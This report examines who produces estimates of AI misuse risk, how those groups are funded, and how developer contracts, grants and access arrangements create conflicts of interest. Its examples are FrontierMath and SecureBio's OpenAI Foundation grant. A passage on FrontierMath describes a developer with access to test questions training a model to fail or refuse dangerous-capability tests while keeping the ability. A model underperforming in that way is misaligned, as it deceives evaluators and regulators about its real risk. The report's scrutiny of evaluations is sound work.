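RAND is the most likely of the five to employ people with first-hand knowledge of attackers. According to RAND, Kyle Kilian, a senior technical analyst who works on AI security, spent 15 years in the US Department of Defense and the intelligence community, including several deployments as an intelligence analyst supporting special operations. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology has also advertised on ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with security clearances, for an engineer to work on AI security and biosecurity. The listing is labeled "Secret", a level of US security clearance.

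A security clearance is weak evidence that someone knows about AI misuse. As RAND explains in a report on clearances, a person gets access to classified information only if an agency finds them eligible, grants the clearance and confirms that they need the particular information. Someone with a clearance may therefore have seen nothing about AI-assisted attacks. Figures based on classified evidence are also harder to weigh, because outsiders can't check that evidence.

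RAND's test of AI agents on biology software did not depend on secret information, and Lee and colleagues list every author's degrees, so their qualifications are easy to check. Nine of the 15 hold doctorates, five in the life sciences and the others in chemical engineering, electrical engineering, physics and social statistics. This mix is well suited to testing whether AI can operate specialist software. Estimating how many people would attempt an attack would require other skills, which the centre might find elsewhere in RAND.

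Epoch AI's work depends mainly on statistics and machine learning. In an analysis of developers' biological tests, Epoch AI compiled published scores and found that AI models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to nearly perfect on most multiple-choice benchmarks, though not on the VCT. This kind of analysis shows which tests can still distinguish one model from another, and it requires little knowledge of viruses or terrorists. A risk modeller has to learn from someone else what a given score would mean for an attack.

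### The skills in shortest supply

Few of the people behind these figures seem to have assessed risk in nuclear power, aviation or insurance. No such work appears in the biographies from Manifund and RAND, although Gealy's engineering comes close, and he is not an author of the cyber report. SaferAI's expert elicitation does follow practice in nuclear power, and its simulations follow practice in nuclear power and finance.

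Safety engineers learn to look for a single cause that defeats several barriers at once. An invented example shows why this matters for AI. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an analyst thinks each step is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of success, depending on how useful AI turns out to be. The average chance per step is 50%, and multiplying four such averages gives about 6%. But if AI is useful for one step, it is probably useful for all of them. The attack's chance of success is then the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 21%, more than three times as high.

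Jackson and colleagues think such links are likely, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Most current risk models ignore these links, partly because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider. SaferAI's method reduces the problem but doesn't estimate the links directly. Its experts estimate every step at a stated level of AI ability, and each run uses only one expert's estimates.

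Experience with reactors would help only to a point, though, because engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. Attackers also adapt to defences, so information about their numbers and habits has to come from people who watch them. Little of this information is public. Criminals publish very little, mostly about their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they noticed and often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

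Murray and colleagues suggest that future models could use a more privileged dataset, like one from Google's threat intelligence teams. The study they have in mind drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. But Google also develops AI, so an outside group that wants better evidence about attackers may have to request it from a company it is supposed to check.

Biological attacks have been so rare that even a well-informed intelligence analyst has very little from which to estimate how many people would attempt one if AI made it easier. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the baseline risk.

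### The same people in several studies

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models on different assumptions and trusting a result more when the models agree on it. This works only if the models are also built by different people, but the author lists and acknowledgements show many connections among the people building them.

The closest connections are in biology. Two SecureBio researchers, Seth Donoughe and Jon Sanders, co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* with 11 others. After the panel made its forecasts, SecureBio and FRI together established that o3 had reached the test score assumed in one of the forecasts. That forecast and the test result are therefore parts of one argument, and an error in the test would affect both.

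Luca Righetti, the second author of the same study, also produced the Centre for the Governance of AI's estimates for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. FRI's result and the Centre's are similar, but they are not fully independent because Righetti worked on both. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues thank John Halstead, who worked with Righetti on related estimates, among their advisers and reviewers.

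RAND and SecureBio also help each other. Lee and colleagues thank SecureBio for discussions about how to test AI models. SecureBio uses *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether models refuse dangerous biological questions and answer harmless ones. RAND helped to develop the benchmark's classification of risks, along with experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. If that classification omits a danger, SecureBio and RAND may well both miss it.

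Even the main survey of weaknesses in these methods comes from people who developed them. Krystal Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, Papadatos and Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, compare SaferAI's approach with one that Jackson proposed. They are frank about the problems with both approaches, but their comparison is not an outside review.

Overlap between expert panels can make their combined estimate less reliable. Suppose two panels of ten experts each make an estimate, and each expert's error is unrelated to anyone else's. If the panels have no members in common, the average of their estimates is as reliable as an estimate from one panel of 20. If five experts sit on both panels, the average is only as reliable as one from about 13 separate experts. Averaging more panels does not reduce errors that every expert makes, perhaps because they all rely on the same test.

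Outsiders cannot tell how much the panels overlap. FRI recruited partly from AI and biosecurity workshops and from think tanks, where staff of the other groups are likely to be found. SaferAI approached people who had an established record in cybersecurity or had taken part in similar studies, so some of its experts may have answered such questions before. Panelists often have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a group could publish how many of them had served on earlier panels or worked for the organisation whose test they were asked about.

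## Who gives the grants and public contracts

Since 2022 Coefficient Giving has directed about $114 million to four of the five groups (Epoch AI, RAND, FRI and SecureBio), counting only grants with a published amount. These grants make up nearly all of Epoch AI's listed donations but only a few percent of RAND's revenue. To judge how much a group depends on a funder, a reader therefore also needs the group's total income over the same period, which is often harder to find.

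### Where the records are and what they omit

| Record | What it shows | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own funding page | Donors, often with dates and sums | Small gifts and the price of paid work |
| The funder's grant database | Sum, date and purpose | Contracts, and the group's other income |
| US tax filings | Total income, spending and assets | The names of a charity's donors, and the most recent year or two |
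| Government procurement records | Who won a contract and its total value | How the members of a consortium divide the money |
| Acknowledgements in a study | Who paid for that study | The sum, and who supports the group as a whole |

The most useful record for these groups is Coefficient Giving's database, whose older pages use the organization's former name, Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving often recommends grants that others pay for, so the database shows who chose the recipient but not always who provided the money. Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, reproduces a call for applications that named the possible funders as Good Ventures (the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started) and more than 20 other philanthropists.

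Good Ventures' database overlaps with Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* both record the same $10.08 million, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. The grantmaker also revised the published amounts of one FRI grant in June 2023 and one SecureBio grant in October 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* reproduces a page about a $121,124 contract with a forecasting company, on which Open Philanthropy explained that it doesn't usually publish such agreements.

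Tax filings show a nonprofit's total income, which grant databases don't, but they become available late. In April 2026, the newest return for FRI on Grantable, a site that compiles data on nonprofits, covered 2024, before FRI received its largest known grant in February 2025.

Multi-year grants can also distort a single year's accounts, because accountants may record the whole sum in the year of the award. Suppose a nonprofit wins a three-year grant of $9 million and gets $1 million a year from everyone else. The large funder's share of income would appear to be 90% in the first year and zero in the next two, but over the three years it is 75%.

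Donor-advised funds make some donors harder to identify. A donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity and later suggests where the money should go, so tax records show the sponsor as the giver rather than the donor. Epoch AI reports that three of its donations came through such funds and names the person behind each one.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI publishes the date and amount of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. The totals from its list in November 2026 were as follows.

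| Donor | Listed donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

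Coefficient Giving's nine grants came to $2.0 million in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024, $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for nearly half of the total. The dependence predates that grant, since Coefficient Giving's share would still be 93% without that month's donations.

The 96% is a share of listed donations, and Epoch AI's total income is larger. The list omits smaller gifts and doesn't include the amount of a donation from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance. It also doesn't include amounts for paid work, including work for developers, and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

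The unlisted sums would have to be large to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's income much. The share would fall to 80% if they came to about $9.8 million, and to half if they came to about $45.6 million. The first amount is possible. The second seems unlikely for an organisation with 34 staff, since it would mean Epoch AI had received almost as much from unlisted sources as from all its listed donors together.

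Most of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch AI is for general support, and about 7% is set aside for specific purposes, such as computing costs or tracking data centres. General support lets Epoch AI choose its own projects, so the funder has little control over any particular result. But Epoch AI's managers presumably know they would struggle to replace this funder.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, finances the second donor in the table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025, compared with roughly $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving. Tallinn's own donation and the fund's two grants make up more than half of the money Epoch AI lists from donors other than Coefficient Giving. Tallinn, his fund and Coefficient Giving gave about 98% of all the money listed.

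### FRI and SecureBio

Seven entries in the grantmaker's records give sums for FRI, and they add up to about $17.8 million.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, February 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| Science of forecasting, December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| Panel of AI experts | $1,071,000 |
| Project with forecasters who disagree about AI | $150,000 |
| Benchmark of AI forecasting | $100,000 |
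| Prize for the report on the 2022 tournament | $75,000 |
| Analysis of past forecasts | $60,000 |

The first of these covers three years at about $3.4 million a year and includes research on how to forecast and estimate existential risks. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records the second, which also covered three years. It followed support in October 2021 for Tetlock's planning work, so the true total is somewhat higher. Open Philanthropy funded the panel of AI experts under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

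These records don't include FRI's income from other sources, so they don't show what share of its income comes from Coefficient Giving. A reader could estimate the share roughly by comparing the 2022 grant with the total income in FRI's tax returns for 2022 to 2024, though FRI may have recorded the whole grant in one year.

FRI's main source of support is now less secure. Coefficient Giving announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to an update on its *Request for Proposals*. The $10.08 million came from its forecasting programme and will last until early 2028 if the three years run from the date of the award. FRI could then apply to the programme on AI risk, which has already paid for some of its work. But that programme exists to reduce AI risk, so it has more of a stake in FRI's findings than one meant to improve forecasting.

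SecureBio's three awards of known size total $8.0 million. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists $4 million over three years from November 2024. The other half went to detecting new pathogens. Open Philanthropy lists $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's monitoring project, and a grant page lists $570,000 for another early-warning project.

SecureBio can spend the general support on either of its divisions, so anywhere from nothing to $4 million of the $8.0 million could have gone to testing AI. Coefficient Giving's share of total income is unknown for both SecureBio and FRI.

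Three-year grants offer some protection. A group that publishes an unwelcome figure in the first year has two more years of income before it needs a renewal, and by then other people may have confirmed or refuted the figure. The protection is weakest in the last year of a grant, and readers can use the dates in a grant database to check whether a study came out then.

### RAND

Six gifts to RAND with published amounts total $40.5 million. The largest, for biosecurity, was $14 million according to Open Philanthropy. That is the better figure unless a later revision of Open Philanthropy's page or RAND's accounts support $16.5 million. The higher figure would raise the total to $43 million but would not change the conclusions below.

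Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 and mentions two from 2024, of $5 million and $2.5 million. Another Open Philanthropy page records $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, a forerunner of the centre that now does most of RAND's AI work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the sixth gift, of $2.5 million in May 2025. The $40.5 million total excludes a gift made in April 2023.

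If RAND had spent the six gifts evenly over three years, each year's share would have equaled about 3% of its annual revenue of $469.7 million, so RAND as a whole could lose this donor without much difficulty.

RAND's centre that studies AI might find it harder to do without a gift than RAND as a whole would. The gift should be compared with the centre's own income, which RAND's overall revenue does not show. If the centre spent $20 million a year, an invented figure, a $6 million gift would cover 30% of its budget but equal only 1.3% of RAND's revenue. A researcher paid by the centre therefore has more reason to care about the second gift than RAND's accountants do.

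The $40.5 million also can't all be counted as money for research on AI misuse. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over all six gifts. He divided the October 2023 and May 2025 gifts among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Only the $14 million and $6 million gifts clearly went to biosecurity or to the technology centre, and part of the $14 million was for training new biosecurity specialists.

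The arrangement drew criticism in Congress. It gives RAND some independence because the donor did not commission any particular study, but Matheny could guess which subjects would interest a donor whose AI governance and biosecurity staff recommended the gifts. Discretion also makes the money harder to trace, since a RAND report may have relied on one of these gifts without the grant database showing it. Readers have to check the report's own funding statement.

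### SaferAI

SaferAI's funding is the least transparent of the five. According to the page for a grant through Manifund, SaferAI could not publish a detailed list of its funders "for various reasons". It described them only as institutional and private, and it might disclose more in private. The statement is at least a year old, so anyone who relies on a SaferAI figure should check its website for a newer list and, if there is none, ask for the names.

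On Manifund, Gleave's grant came out of a remaining budget of about $125,000, while SaferAI's leaders thought they could use at least €2 million more. At the time, SaferAI's executive director took no salary and lived on grants from elsewhere. Whoever made those grants was in effect paying for SaferAI's leadership, but the money would not have appeared in its accounts.

Because the list is missing, an outsider can't rule out that a developer pays SaferAI, or tell whether SaferAI shares a funder with FRI or Epoch AI. The missing list is not evidence that a developer does pay SaferAI. Epoch AI depends heavily on one funder, but readers can at least see this and allow for it.

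### Public contracts

Governments also pay for this work. The European Commission's AI Office chose a consortium that includes SecureBio and SaferAI to help it implement the EU's AI Act, as SecureBio (2026) announced in February. The consortium will monitor how AI might make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats accessible to more people. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium, and the other members are the Centre for the Governance of AI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp.

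SecureBio's part of the work lasts three years. SecureBio will fit existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessment framework and develop new tests for threats they miss. It will also compare AI models with human experts and build the software for running the tests. SecureBio describes this as its second major government contract for biological tests of AI, after an award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It did not say how much either was worth.

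Public money of this kind makes a group less dependent on both philanthropists and developers. The size of this effect is unclear without knowing the amounts, and a contract's total value would not show SecureBio's or SaferAI's share. Procurement notices are still worth checking because they can show what the client asked for.

As a government client, the Commission needs tests that it can apply to many models and defend when companies object to the results. SecureBio gains if regulators accept the Virology Capabilities Test as a standard, so it has a reason to defend the test despite its known limits. Neither interest clearly pushes estimates of risk up or down.

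The contract also adds a connection between groups whose figures a reader might treat as separate evidence. Gleave, who gave SaferAI its Manifund grant, co-founded FAR.AI. When he made the grant, he stated that he had no significant relationship with SaferAI's team. The grant appears to predate the contract, and such statements can quickly go out of date in a small field.

Epoch AI also has public clients, and lists consultations for the EU AI Office and the British government's science and technology department. RAND gets much more money from US federal agencies than from philanthropists, so a reader worried about funding should probably check first which agency paid for the report.

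### The funders' stakes in Anthropic

Two of the people behind these grants, Tallinn and Moskovitz, invested early in the AI developer Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). The other investors it names are Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now called Macroscopic Ventures and makes its own grants for AI safety. Four of the five named investors finance AI safety work, directly or through a foundation, and three of them have links to donors on Epoch AI's list.

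Tallinn's investment in Anthropic made him a billionaire, according to the Kazakh edition of *Forbes* (*Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером*, 2026). Moskovitz funds the grantmaker and sits on its board, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. So an Anthropic investor helps govern the organisation that provides most of Epoch AI's donations.

The evidence about how the two men hold their stakes now is weaker. According to Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If that is right, they can no longer profit personally from those shares, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still increase the amount they can give away. The claim is second-hand and does not establish whether the stake was their entire holding. Tallinn's reported fortune suggests that he has a large holding, but it does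 not show whether he owns the shares himself or through a fund.

Official records may not settle the matter. A US company's prospectus must name anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, 5% of which is $75 billion, so an investor could own shares worth billions without being named. A private foundation's tax return gives more detail about its investments, but the latest figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which show assets of $7.94 billion, are for 2024, before the reported transfer.

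Even a small stake in Anthropic can be worth far more than the grants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion. A hypothetical 0.1% stake would have lost about $760 million in that fall, more than six times the $114 million that Coefficient Giving has directed to the four groups.

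Such a stake could push an estimate in either direction, as a developer's own payments can. An investor in Anthropic might prefer high risk estimates for the industry if buyers and regulators think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Tallinn told the BBC that AI training needs to stop (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*), which runs against his financial interest, at least on the surface. The BBC also reported that critics say the largest developers support regulation to protect their lead, and that dire predictions advertise the product. Neither criticism fits a call to stop training very well, since a halt would also apply to Anthropic.

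The investments are a conflict of interest whether or not anyone has acted on them. They matter most for figures that compare Anthropic with its competitors, and much less for figures about AI in general.

Anthropic's success may soon produce more donors with the same conflict. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion based on the listing price. That is about 14 times the assets of the Good Ventures Foundation in 2024. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many of its employees will be able to sell or donate most of their shares from next spring.

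Nobody knows yet how much of this money will go to research on AI risk, and Pollard describes nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare that hope for a share. But even a small part of it would exceed everything the groups in this report have received so far. A group that accepted it could truthfully report no payments from Anthropic while depending on people whose wealth is mostly Anthropic shares. Disclosure rules that cover only company payments would miss this, so a funding page should also identify donors who founded, work for or hold large stakes in a developer.

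## What developers pay for and what access they control

Developers pay some of these groups directly for work such as building benchmarks and testing models. They also decide who may examine a model before its release, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. OpenAI's dealings with Epoch AI and SecureBio are the best documented examples.

### OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and at the time leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that scored a little over 25%. The same day, a revised version of the benchmark's paper included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

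OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned these problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only in time for the o3 launch. When Epoch AI then announced the partnership, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

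The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against leaks, such as not discussing the problems by email. Epoch AI told some of them, but not systematically, that an AI company was paying, and it did not name the company. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reported that an Epoch AI contractor complained online that contributors did not know of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier and that the organisation should have negotiated harder.

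The contract kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI to contributors, but that only partly excuses its silence. By its own account, Epoch AI could still have told all of them that the sponsor was an AI company, and they might then have asked what the company would receive in return.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems. Critics wanted this verbal promise in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, since an outsider could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it. Even without training on a test, a developer that has the answers can run it on many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The developer could do this far less often if it had to submit each version to Epoch AI for grading.

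Epoch AI's protection against both problems was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said it was still in development. The mathematician believed that o3's score was genuine, but added that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. So at the launch, and for at least a month afterwards, the only evidence for o3's 25% score was the claim of OpenAI, which had the answers.

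A set of 50 problems can expose large distortions but not small ones. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right about 95% of the time. If its true rate were only 5%, it would typically get two or three right, and the discrepancy would be obvious. If its true rate were 20%, it would typically get about 10 right, well within the range expected at 25%.

Meyer quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of designing the o3 presentation to make the model look closer to human-level AI than it was. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems in training. Neither the accusation nor the lack of an answer is evidence that the score was inflated. The affair damaged Epoch AI's credibility mainly because readers had assumed that no developer could see the problems, and Epoch AI had not corrected them.

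Epoch AI has not published how much OpenAI paid for the benchmark. One outside estimate, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements and payments per problem, put the benchmark's cost at $400,000 to $2 million. If OpenAI paid even the lower amount in 2024, it gave Epoch AI more that year than any listed donor except Coefficient Giving.

FrontierMath doesn't measure misuse, but a developer could sign the same kind of contract for a test of virology or hacking. The developer would then be tempted to lower the score rather than raise it, because a low score on a dangerous skill makes a model look safer. A developer that had the questions could train a model to fail or refuse them while keeping most of the underlying ability. Anyone who relies on a benchmark score should therefore find out who owns the questions and whether the model's developer has seen them.

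### Epoch AI's later work for developers

After the affair, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It continued to work for developers and lists the following paid or collaborative projects.

| Developer | Projects |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for its open problems (both 2026) |
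| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

By publishing this list, Epoch AI keeps the part of its promise that concerns sponsors, but the entries omit the terms of data access, which readers have to look for in each publication. Those terms still matter, since in 2026 Epoch AI tested a Google DeepMind system on a benchmark whose core problems it had written for one of Google DeepMind's direct competitors.

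Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Any profit helps pay for its public research. These rates prevent charitable donations from subsidising wealthy companies, but some of Epoch AI's public research then depends on keeping those companies as clients.

### What SecureBio sells

Developers typically pay for SecureBio's evaluations of their models, according to Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's detection division. For example, OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 assessment. SecureBio accepts no funding for some other evaluations. Readers can check the report on each model to see whether the developer paid.

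SecureBio's relationship with developers goes beyond evaluation fees. Mueller and Donoughe write that it licenses its tests to several developers. It also supplied training datasets, and lists of dangerous biological topics that developers use to filter what a model learns from, and these went into the design of several leading models. This work probably reduces risk more directly than another benchmark would, but it creates a conflict of interest like that of an auditor who audits books it helped to prepare. If SecureBio tests a model whose training data was filtered using its own lists, it has a professional interest in finding that the filtering worked, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

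Developers also report SecureBio's results themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, has separate sections on the evaluations by SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because the developer decides how to summarise such findings, SecureBio's own report on the same model is the better source for how serious SecureBio thought its findings were.

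### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio's detection division $17.2 million, more than twice the $8.0 million in known awards to SecureBio from Coefficient Giving. The grant pays for about a year's work on an early-warning system that sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to look for new or engineered pathogens. SecureBio plans to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, and to start collecting swabs in three more cities.

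The foundation is separate from the company that sells ChatGPT, but Kaufman described the two as closely linked. The foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter of the company, and their boards are almost identical. The grant grew out of conversations that began at the company. In May 2025 Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the foundation and continued the talks there.

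SecureBio relies on a firewall between its detection division, which received the money, and its AI team, which tests OpenAI's models. The two have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables. The foundation required that only detection spend the grant, and detection keeps the money in its own account. The agreement does not restrict what anyone at SecureBio may publish or say, and nobody in detection reviews the AI team's evaluations before publication. According to Kaufman, Shavit made clear that the foundation did not want to influence those evaluations and asked to see SecureBio's policies to make sure they were robust.

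The firewall separates the two divisions' money and authority, but it doesn't stop information from passing between them. Staff throughout SecureBio could know about the pending grant, and the AI team's leaders certainly did. The divisions also work together. In 2025 the AI team helped build a tool that sorts the suspicious genetic sequences the detection system finds.

A grant restricted to one division may still benefit another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nonprofit spends all $4 million of its general support on detection, then receives a restricted grant that covers the same work. It can move the $4 million to testing AI, so the testers gain $4 million even though none of the restricted money goes to them. The effect is smaller if the grant pays mainly for new work, and much of SecureBio's grant seems to. Measuring the effect would require both divisions' budgets from before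 and after the grant.

### The assessment published while the grant was pending

Kaufman's main evidence that the firewall works is the AI team's assessment of GPT-5.5, which tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026. By then the detection team had been negotiating with the foundation for months and had received encouraging signals but no decision. Kaufman considered this the most sensitive stage. A damaging report could have cost SecureBio its largest known grant.

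SecureBio's AI team still published an assessment in which it reported shortcomings in the model's safeguards and concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". The team also said it had not systematically tested whether determined users could get past the safeguards.

This is good evidence that nobody suppressed the findings, but weaker evidence that the grant had no effect on the wording. In the assessment's opening summary, the AI team called the model's refusals "relatively robust" before turning to their limits, whereas Kaufman later described the safeguards on some of the tests as illusory. The difference may be innocent, since the summary drew on several kinds of test and Kaufman was describing particular ones. But someone who read only the summary would be less worried than someone who read Kaufman,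 and nobody can know how the AI team would have written it if no grant had been pending.

OpenAI invited SecureBio back to test its next major model, so a critical report did not end the evaluator's access, at least in this case. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes better access than before, including to a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The findings were again partly unfavourable. For instance, the model refused a smaller share of high-risk questions than the best performers on SecureBio's test of refusals.

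### Objections to the grant

Kaufman shared his doubts about the grant when he announced it. He asked readers to say so if SecureBio ever seemed unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh to compensate, and several readers did.

One critic argued that disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and that real independence would require a multi-year grant, so that SecureBio would not have to please OpenAI again so soon. Kaufman answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding and that this might have been a strategic mistake. The criticism seems right. SecureBio's detection team will want more money at about the time its AI team is testing OpenAI's next models, so the sensitive stage of April 2026 is likely to recur every year.

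The same critic asked whether the AI team had felt free to object. Kaufman replied that its members had repeatedly encouraged him to accept the grant because they did not expect the money to affect their work. Their support makes it less likely that anyone forced the grant on them, but it is weak evidence against unconscious bias, which people are bad at predicting in themselves. Kaufman has promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone uses detection's funding to put pressure on the AI team. However, he thinks a gradual drift towards generosity that nobody asks for is the more realistic danger, and his promise does not protect against that.

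Other objections concerned OpenAI's behaviour more than SecureBio's. The grant might make OpenAI feel freer to build models with dangerous biological abilities, or help it deflect criticism by pointing to its good works. Kaufman shared the second worry and called it his largest. On the first, he argued that a single grant is tiny compared with the commercial pressure on OpenAI to move quickly and the legal and reputational pressure on it to be careful. The critic replied that OpenAI was reckless and that the pressure to be careful had clearly failed. Kaufman agreed, but said that a company already moving as fast as it can could hardly speed up because of a grant for monitoring wastewater. His argument is the stronger one, but it does not bear on whether SecureBio's figures are reliable.

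Kaufman also estimated that refusing only money connected with OpenAI would have delayed the detection division's work by about six months. Refusing money connected with any AI company would have done far more harm, he thought. He counted donations from Anthropic's employees in that category, and probably Coefficient Giving's money too. Without any of these sources, he said, raising funds would have been extremely hard, and the division would probably have had to shrink a great deal or take on less valuable work to satisfy other donors.

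These are a recipient's estimates of what it would have lost by refusing a gift, and no one else has checked them. A group anxious about its independence could choose to accept a loss of six months. The wider refusal might have ended much of the programme, so it is unrealistic to demand that such groups avoid everyone whose wealth depends on AI. By Kaufman's own estimate, SecureBio could have managed under a narrower rule against taking money from companies whose models it tests.

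Some comparable organisations have such rules. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, charges a market rate for evaluations but refuses separate grants from organisations it evaluates. Whether SecureBio's grant would break this rule depends on whether the OpenAI Foundation counts as OpenAI. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets a 10% cap on the share of revenue that comes from developers, and explicitly includes charities acting on their behalf. If the foundation counted as such a charity, a group that took $17.2 million from it in one year would need total revenue of at least $172 million to stay within the cap.

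### The fund behind the Virology Capabilities Test

Developers also pay for research through a shared fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. They set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

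The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation with no stake in AI, originally ran the fund and passed on the developers' money. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the Forum, which is the developers' own association, has directly managed the fund that pays people to examine the developers' products.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that this fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is now close to a standard. FRI has used it in its forecasts, and SecureBio is adapting it for the European Commission. A regulator that uses the test to check OpenAI or Google is therefore relying on a measure those companies helped fund.

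The test's alarming results would be surprising if its funders had wanted a lenient measure. They are more likely to influence research through the fund's choice of topics, because it invites proposals on particular subjects and researchers working on other subjects have to find money elsewhere. The fund chose the 11 grantees in its second group from more than 100 proposals, and they shared more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Outsiders cannot see which proposals the fund rejected.

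SecureBio is also in that second group, with a project on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The group also includes FAR.AI and Nemesys Insights, which belong to the same European consortium as SecureBio, so half of the consortium's six members have received grants from a fund that developers support. Apollo is another grantee, and its grant was announced two weeks after it published its rule against separate grants. The grant may be consistent with the rule as written, because a pooled fund is not an organisation that Apollo evaluates, but some of the money came from developers.

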